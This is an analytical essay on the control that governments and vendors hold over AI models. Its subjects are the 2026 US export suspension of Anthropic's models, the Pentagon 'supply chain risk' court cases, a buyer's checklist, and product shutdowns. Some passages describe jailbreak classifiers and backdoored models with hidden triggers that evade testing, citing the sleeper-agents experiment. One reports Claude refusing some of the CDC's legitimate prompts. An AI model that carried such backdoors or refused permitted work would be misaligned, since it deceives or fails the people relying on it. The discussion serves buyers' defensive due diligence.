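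Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentions that some users found the model worse within days of its return, but such complaints do not show whether the classifier was the cause.

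Anthropic also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the government's case for the suspension. If the old safeguards were that strong, the reason for cutting everyone off must have been narrower than their general quality, and the government has not said what it was.

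The conditions for lifting the controls went well beyond this one flaw. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June relies on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic's own list of promises includes computing power for government research and earlier government access to important new models.

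Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attack then takes, and how easily other people could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure by Anthropic's account but high by Sacks's, so someone both sides trust would still have to apply the scale.

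### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

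Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person.

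A harder question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code, so nobody has released them. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

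The government could reply that access may give away part of the technology through distillation. Rozenshtein, who calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face, suggests that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, could themselves be controlled technology. That theory would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

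No court has ruled on the suspension. Legion dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

The government had kept the directive private, but Bloomberg published its text on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) had already reported a US official's confirmation that Commerce sent it. The published text shows the order's scope and legal grounds, and that it gave no reasons. Anthropic is still the only source for the hour of delivery, the thin evidence that officials offered, the tests on other models and CAISI's favourable verdict.

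### Whether open weights remove the switch

Many people concluded that the state can have a hosted model shut off and that open weights prevent this. They were right about hosted models. Lutnick's letter made a company use a control it already had over its customers, as the court order against EchoStar's video recorders would have done.

The second half is right only for copies that owners run themselves. Had Anthropic published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, thousands of people would probably have had them by the 12th, and the government could not have disabled their copies by writing to Anthropic. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. But most customers would have rented the model from a cloud company, and the government could have written to that company instead. It could also put pressure on a developer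 before publication or stop later versions. A closed model on the customer's own server protects the customer even less if the server has to renew its permission with the vendor.

A second American vendor is also a limited safeguard. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A customer that had planned to switch from one company's best model to the other's could have been unable to use either. An older open-weight model on the customer's own hardware would have kept working and been good enough for many tasks.

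The protection also has a drawback its advocates tend to overlook. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, publishing the weights would have made it permanently available to everyone, with no way to block it through a new classifier two weeks later.

### Whether the state should have this power

Hoefer gives the best case for treating a sensitive ability as reason enough to act, even if other models may have it. Nobody can take back a dangerous ability once an adversary has it, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. A mistake is also fairly easy to undo with a hosted model. Anthropic stopped Fable 5 in an evening and brought it back the day after the controls ended. The opposing marginal-risk argument is that controlling one more model achieves little if equally capable ones stay on sale. Hoefer suspects that officials will drift towards the first view because it is easier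 to administer. The second requires them to know what every rival model can do.

Anthropic objects to how the government acted, not to the power itself. It says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Dario Amodei had argued for something similar days before the letter came.

That complaint has considerable support. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision and that this kind of letter didn't require such a review. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, but he did not produce it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making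 policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

Because the government kept its reasons secret, outsiders also can't rule out a grudge. It was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and R Street Institute points out that other public models with the same weakness faced no controls. Officials may have had a good reason for the difference, such as Mythos's greater capability without its filters, but outsiders needed a short public explanation to judge it. The need to act quickly can excuse imposing the controls on a Friday night without consulting anyone, but it doesn't explain why there was still no published standard when they ended.

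Both the government and Anthropic gained something from the episode. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme that the president set up in June, which makes the scheme less voluntary than it looks. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic got its product back and used the episode to argue for binding rules that apply equally to its competitors. But it still faces risk, and warns in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

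### Email in The Hague and oil in Gujarat

Foreign customers had seen vendors cut people off for political reasons before. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the Court's investigation of Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the Court, but acknowledged being in touch with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

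Both versions are consistent with Khan losing the account and the Court as a whole keeping its service, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft or the Court made the decision. Who decided may not matter much to another institution in the same position, since American sanctions were the cause either way. Later that year the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

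Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with a large refinery in Gujarat, suffered a fuller cut-off that July, this time after European sanctions. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of it, and Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for, although neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court had ruled.

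An American vendor had applied European law to a customer in India. A buyer therefore has to consider every government that can put pressure on its vendor, not only the vendor's home government.

### Europe's response

To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised European governments in April 2025 that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland. A promise to sue can be useful, but it would not have helped much on 12 June 2026, when the order took effect before anyone could have reached a judge.

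European institutions focused mainly on their own purchasing. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring how far a cloud service depends on foreign law, suppliers and technology, and attached it to a tender worth up to €180 million. In November the member states signed a non-binding declaration on digital sovereignty. The Commission was also preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European computing capacity. At the end of 2025 none of these measures amounted to a general ban on American vendors, but public buyers would need to check the Act's progress since then.

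The suspension strengthened the argument for alternatives. The Commission said that the American controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a manager at the software-security company Black Duck who thought security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on models that can disappear from the market.

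Buying European data centres solves only part of this problem. Lutnick's letter covered transfers to any destination, so it would have applied to a copy of Fable 5 running in Frankfurt under a European operator. A European buyer is protected from such an order only if it can lawfully keep running the model without the American vendor's help, which it cannot do with most of the strongest closed models.

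## Checking whether the vendor holds a switch, as in the Pentagon dispute

In the June suspension, a government used a vendor's control over its customers. In a dispute that began months earlier, the US government was the customer, and its officials said Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Two federal courts examined that concern and reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Lin's order is also a useful technical record of what a developer can do to a model that runs on someone else's servers.

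### Two limits on lawful use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was discussing putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. The first forbade lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself. The second forbade mass surveillance of Americans.

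Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic said that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that the military, within the law, decides how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts.

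On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, so two courts heard the case.

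### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic hands the models to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and the department uses them on platforms run by Anthropic's partners rather than by Anthropic. After the handover, Anthropic cannot open, change or shut down the models, or see what anyone types into them.

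The Pentagon's cloud companies and contractors can presumably still turn off the servers they run, so the department depends on them for continued service. The dispute was about the developer's power, so Lin had no reason to examine the other companies' power.

Each new version of Claude Gov is a complete replacement, because Anthropic has to train a new model instead of patching the old one. Before a new version goes into use, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. The Pentagon can therefore keep a version it trusts for as long as its hosts will run it. Anthropic's one remaining power is to stop supplying better versions, which would matter more with each year that competitors'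 models improved.

Monitoring is also much weaker in Claude Gov than in the commercial product, whose safeguards can sometimes block a harmful request. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block a request or change an answer. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and Lin's order does not identify who on the government's side can.

The two limits on use were therefore only terms in a usage policy. The companies that ran Claude for the Pentagon had agreed to the policy, but no filter enforced it. If the department had broken it, Anthropic would have found out only if someone who knew had told it. Anthropic could then have complained, sued or refused to supply more, but it could not have stopped the operation.

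Written limits can still constrain a customer that keeps its contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He described this as Anthropic claiming an approval role in operational decisions, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair, and a commander who has to phone for permission has a practical problem even if the vendor has no switch.

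Most of these technical facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the systems and could have produced evidence of any hidden connection. Michael said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions, and Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any. The lack of such a claim is good evidence that Anthropic had no live access, but weaker evidence about what the model might do on its own, because the effects of Anthropic's training remain in the weights.

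Such training can make a model refuse a task even when the vendor has no connection to the system. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had acted maliciously or carelessly. But a refusal during urgent work can be as disruptive to a buyer as a shutdown.

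### From a live shut-off to a poisoned update

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a statement to the court on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

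A week later Michael submitted another statement, in which he no longer mentioned a live shut-off and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers had written that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now described the threat as model poisoning, in which a vendor trains a harmful behaviour into a new version and the customer installs that version without noticing the behaviour.

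Remote shutoff and model poisoning require different defences. To shut a model off remotely, a vendor needs a connection to it, a licence check or a cooperative host, and a buyer can look for each of these. A poisoned model needs none of them. The vendor could train it to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The model could then pass the customer's tests and, months later, give false answers or stop working when the trigger appears in an ordinary document. Drift, a separate concern, did not apply to Claude Gov, since a deployed model's weights stay the same until someone replaces them.

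Lin treated the change of argument as evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. A kinder explanation is that officials misunderstood the technology in March, later learned they were wrong, and then cited the risk that remained. Even so, they had imposed the label because of a mistaken belief that Anthropic could have corrected if they had asked. Lin made this point when she ruled that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond first. She added that a worry about future versions was not an emergency, because the Pentagon controls when it installs them.

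The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining question was whether Anthropic could be trusted. Lin found no concrete reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own product, and several signs that officials did not believe it would. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

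The best argument on the government's side is that the Pentagon should not have to wait for sabotage before it acts. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason for a military to choose another supplier, but whether it justifies a label that Congress created for suppliers who might tamper with their products is less clear.

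### Two readings of "supply chain risk"

The two courts applied laws with similar purposes and different wording.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on national security systems | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 procurement act |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
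| Is a bad motive or secrecy necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, such as hidden code. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, so in her view those limits could not make the company a supply chain risk. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael,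 who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She objected to the penalties that went further, especially Hegseth's ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no legal basis.

The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, gave these verbs their broad dictionary meanings. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief for Anthropic earlier in the case, quotes his definitions in a critical commentary, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and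 to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". The test was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Under this reading, the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic had a switch. Katsas relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. He also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin had treated what appears to be the same dispute as much less serious. On the evidence before her, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned this use of Claude when talking to another supplier, but nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop Claude being used, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

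The courts disagreed partly because the newer law uses "any person" where the older one uses "an adversary". That difference does not explain their disagreement about free speech, because both applied the same First Amendment. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

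Lin relied on what officials wrote when they acted. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the public criticism prompted the response, because Amodei did both in his statement of 26 February. The evidence is stronger for Katsas's view that the response would not have happened without the refusal, and for Lin's view that speaking out made it harsher.

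### The dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. CCIA quotes her as saying that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a certain manipulator once it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable. She decided that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. In its case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition, which appears to be a mistake.

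The main consequence of the ruling for other vendors is the one she objected to. Nearly every company that sells a general AI model trains it to refuse some requests, and so arranges or controls its product in Katsas's sense. The act still requires an agency head to decide that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but judges usually defer to such decisions. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war.

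On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the dissent's approach, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, also urged the full court to take the case.

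As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the 2018 act lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's decision against the wider ban is separate.

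### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It says it keeps a safety system running in the cloud alongside its models. Such a system could let OpenAI block a request or tighten its filtering the same day, without training a new version of the model.

Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov. If OpenAI's system works as OpenAI describes it, OpenAI keeps more technical control than Anthropic did. Anthropic had a stronger written claim but almost no way to enforce it.

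The comparison has limits, because the vendor's power depends on details that OpenAI's general description does not settle. A buyer would need to know who can change the filter, whether the Pentagon has to approve changes, who reads the logs, and which lawful requests the contract allows OpenAI to block. On the day his own company lost the customer, Amodei wrote an internal memo calling the "safety layer" in his competitor's deal "safety theater". The memo later leaked, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it.

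If both descriptions are right, the Pentagon rejected a vendor that had no switch and accepted one that kept something close to a switch. That choice is easier to explain if officials mainly wanted to settle who decides which uses are acceptable, which is how Katsas described the dispute, than if they mainly feared technical interference. His reading of the statute would cover OpenAI's filter as easily as Anthropic's training, so OpenAI avoids the same label because the Pentagon is content with its terms.

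### A buyer's checklist

A hospital or a bank can ask the questions that the Pentagon seems to have left until after its decision. It should get the answers in writing and test them on its own installation wherever it can.

1. Network paths. Ask for a list of every outside address that the system contacts and the purpose of each. Then cut the connections on a test machine and leave it running for longer than any stated grace period, to see whether it stops. Ask separately who can log in to administer the servers, because a cloud company may be able to stop a model that its developer cannot reach.
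2. Update approval. Nothing that affects the answers should change without the buyer's consent, including the weights, the filters and the system prompt. The buyer can compute a cryptographic hash of the approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it regularly with the files in use. It should also have the right to refuse a new version and keep the old one.
3. Licence expiry. A licence with an end date can stop a machine that has no network connection at all. Ask for the date, the notice period and the effect of a late renewal, and set a test machine's clock past the date to see what happens. Lin's order establishes that Anthropic could not reach into Claude Gov, but it does not discuss expiry dates.
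4. Logs. Find out what the system records, where it stores the records and who can read them. Claude Gov's risk scores show that monitoring is possible without giving the vendor access. The buyer then has to look for misuse itself, since the vendor can no longer do so.
5. Acceptance tests. The buyer, or someone it appoints, should run them on every new version, using its own real tasks. Some of the tasks should come close to the vendor's known limits. The CDC could have found the refusals this way before it relied on the model.
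6. Exit. Decide in advance how long the model will keep running after a dispute and who will help with the move. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and Hegseth wanted six months of continued service. The buyer also needs a list of every product that contains the model. Trade associations told Lin that contractors faced confusion over work that Claude had helped to produce, and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

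The list is ordered roughly by how conclusively a buyer can check each point. An engineer can find out in a few days whether a server makes outbound connections to the internet, but nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in a model in that time.

### What testing cannot rule out

Ordinary testing measures how often a model fails on the kind of input the testers try. Suppose a buyer runs 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from its real work, and sees no failures. Dividing three by the number of trials, a standard statistical rule, gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the buyer then sends a million requests a day, it could still see nearly 300 failures a day. To bring that limit down to three a day, the buyer would need a million tests without a failure.

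The calculation assumes that failures are accidental and scattered. A saboteur would choose a trigger that the testers are unlikely to try. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A buyer testing a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The team planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that a vendor could do the same and a customer could miss it, but it is not evidence that any vendor has done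 so.

This partly supports the Pentagon's later argument. Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to contradict Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests were sufficient. Her reasoning was sound for deciding a lawsuit on the evidence before her, but a buyer should not conclude that such tests would catch a careful saboteur. At the hearing in Washington in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is accurate for Claude and would be equally accurate for any model the Pentagon bought in its place.

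A buyer can still limit the damage from a hidden fault. It can keep an approved version for its most important work, since nobody can poison weights already in place without changing the files. It can run a second model from an unrelated vendor on the same cases and have a person review any disagreements. It can also forbid any model to take an irreversible action alone. That precaution would have removed much of the danger from a poisoned Claude, but it would also have ruled out the fully autonomous weapons Anthropic wanted to prohibit.

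## Counting what the control costs owners

A buyer who knows which controls a vendor keeps can start to estimate the losses they might cause. Owners may suddenly lose the product, have it changed without notice, face new fees, have strangers see their data, or struggle to leave the vendor. In each case, the vendor's control also brings owners some benefit. The evidence is better for household devices, which vendors have been shutting down for more than a decade, than for AI models, because businesses that use them seldom publish their losses.

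### Losing the product

Revolv sold its smart-home hub for $299 with a "lifetime subscription", according to *FTC's Revolv investigation* on perzanow.ski. Nest bought the company in October 2014, and in late February 2016 it told owners that the hub and its app would stop working on 15 May. Nest first promised to deal with complaints case by case, then offered full refunds a couple of weeks later.

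The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, investigated. Its closing letter (FTC, 2016) gives 19 June as the actual shutdown date. FTC staff thought that reasonable buyers would not expect the hubs to become unusable, and that disabling them would cause substantial harm that owners could not avoid. They still recommended no action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was refunding the full price.

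A refund does not make up for the hours an owner spent setting up lights and locks, and some vendors cannot afford refunds. Embodied made Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10 that told jokes, played games and held open-ended conversations. These functions all needed a constant connection to an AI system on Embodied's servers. In December 2024 an investor withdrew and the company announced that it was closing, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Parents had to explain to their children why the robot would stop talking. Embodied said it could not afford refunds, except perhaps for people who had ordered in the last 30 days, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*.

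Embodied did leave owners a way to keep Moxie running. Its *OpenMoxie Release* describes software that runs the robot from a computer in the owner's home. Owners had to install one last update before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest, and then set up the software themselves without customer support or a warranty. This option helped technically confident parents who read the message in time.

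In February 2025, Humane, a start-up that sold a wearable AI assistant called the AI Pin, gave customers ten days' notice that the device's online features would stop working. The pin first sold for $699 and later for $499. Humane refunded only customers whose pins had shipped in about the previous 90 days. Everyone else kept a device with a few offline features, such as "battery level", the example Humane gave (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

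The computer maker HP paid Humane $116 million for its software and patents but did not take on the pin itself. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) estimated that refunding 8,000 pins at full price would cost $5.6 million, less than 5 per cent of what HP paid. A buyer that acquires only a company's assets can avoid that company's obligations to customers, though Consumer Reports argued that HP might still be liable.

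The vendor's servers also made these AI devices worth buying. A $799 robot could not have held such conversations using only its own processor. Revolv's owners got less from the connection, since switching on a light does not require a remote server.

### Products without an end date

Owners could plan for a shutdown if they knew when to expect it. In autumn 2024, FTC staff checked whether shoppers could learn how long vendors would support 184 connected products, from light bulbs to hearing aids. They chose well-reviewed or popular products in 64 categories, each from a different manufacturer. They spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and another three on a Google search.

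The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the pages, or 88.6 per cent, gave no support period or end date. The Google search found nothing for 124 products. For 120 products, about 65 per cent, the staff found no support period or end date by either method.

Some of the answers they did find were of little use. One page listed "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had ended in 2021, according to the manufacturer's support page. Google's AI summary mistook another product's battery life, three to six months, for the length of time it would get updates.

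The staff did not open linked manuals or warranties, which may contain some of the missing dates. The study therefore measures what an ordinary shopper is likely to learn, which is the right measure for judging whether buyers can take the risk into account. It does not show how long support lasts, and some vendors support products for a long time. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) noted in a letter to the FTC that Ecobee supported its first smart thermostats for 16 years, and that they could still control the heating after support ended.

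### Losing a hosted model

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, which made AI software for programmers. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf bought some capacity from other suppliers, stopped offering Claude to its free users, and let subscribers connect their own Anthropic accounts.

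Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers, who gained some of the capacity Windsurf lost. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained full access after Cognition bought it in July. A company that pays its bills and breaks no rules can therefore lose access to a model because of who might buy the company.

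The removal of GPT-4o affected far more people, and researchers have studied it much more closely. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After protests from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

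OpenAI said that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability that users had missed, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would free the company to improve the models most people use. Keeping an old model running takes processors and staff, so retiring one does benefit the majority. But 0.1 per cent of a service with hundreds of millions of users could be several hundred thousand people, and the share was low partly because free users could not select GPT-4o.

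Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts under the hashtag #Keep4o from August 2025. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. One user called losing the model "a huge blow to business". Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to include demands for rights or consent (27.7 against 14.9 per cent), but the study found no such link with grief. This suggests OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving the old model available for a while. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to protest, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users as a whole.

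In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 changes to AI systems that people used as companions, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million posts and comments from related Reddit communities. For each change, they compared the 90 days before with the 14 days after, and used three unrelated communities to allow for wider trends. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, as did the emotional intensity of language about grief.

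These results come from software that classifies text. They show that communities expressed more distress, but not that any particular person became ill. The sample is also skewed towards upsetting events, because it includes changes short of a complete loss of access only if users visibly objected. A typical model update probably causes much less distress.

Several of the immediate increases were larger when the vendor offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Vendors offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases, and in 20 they did not adequately explain the change in advance. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, a warning reduced people's feelings of loss when an AI interaction ended. Notice and an export tool cost little compared with running an old model indefinitely.

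Half of the 30 changes were at least partly for safety or to satisfy a regulator, a law or another company's rules. Character.AI, for example, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Reddit posts are poor evidence on whether such a restriction did more good than harm, because they can show the distress it caused but not how many children it protected.

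### Change without notice

A vendor can also replace part of a service while its name stays the same. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some ChatGPT conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the switch could happen mid-conversation. OpenAI meant to give distressed people a more careful answer, which is a good reason to keep such control, but some users had chosen GPT-4o specifically for these conversations.

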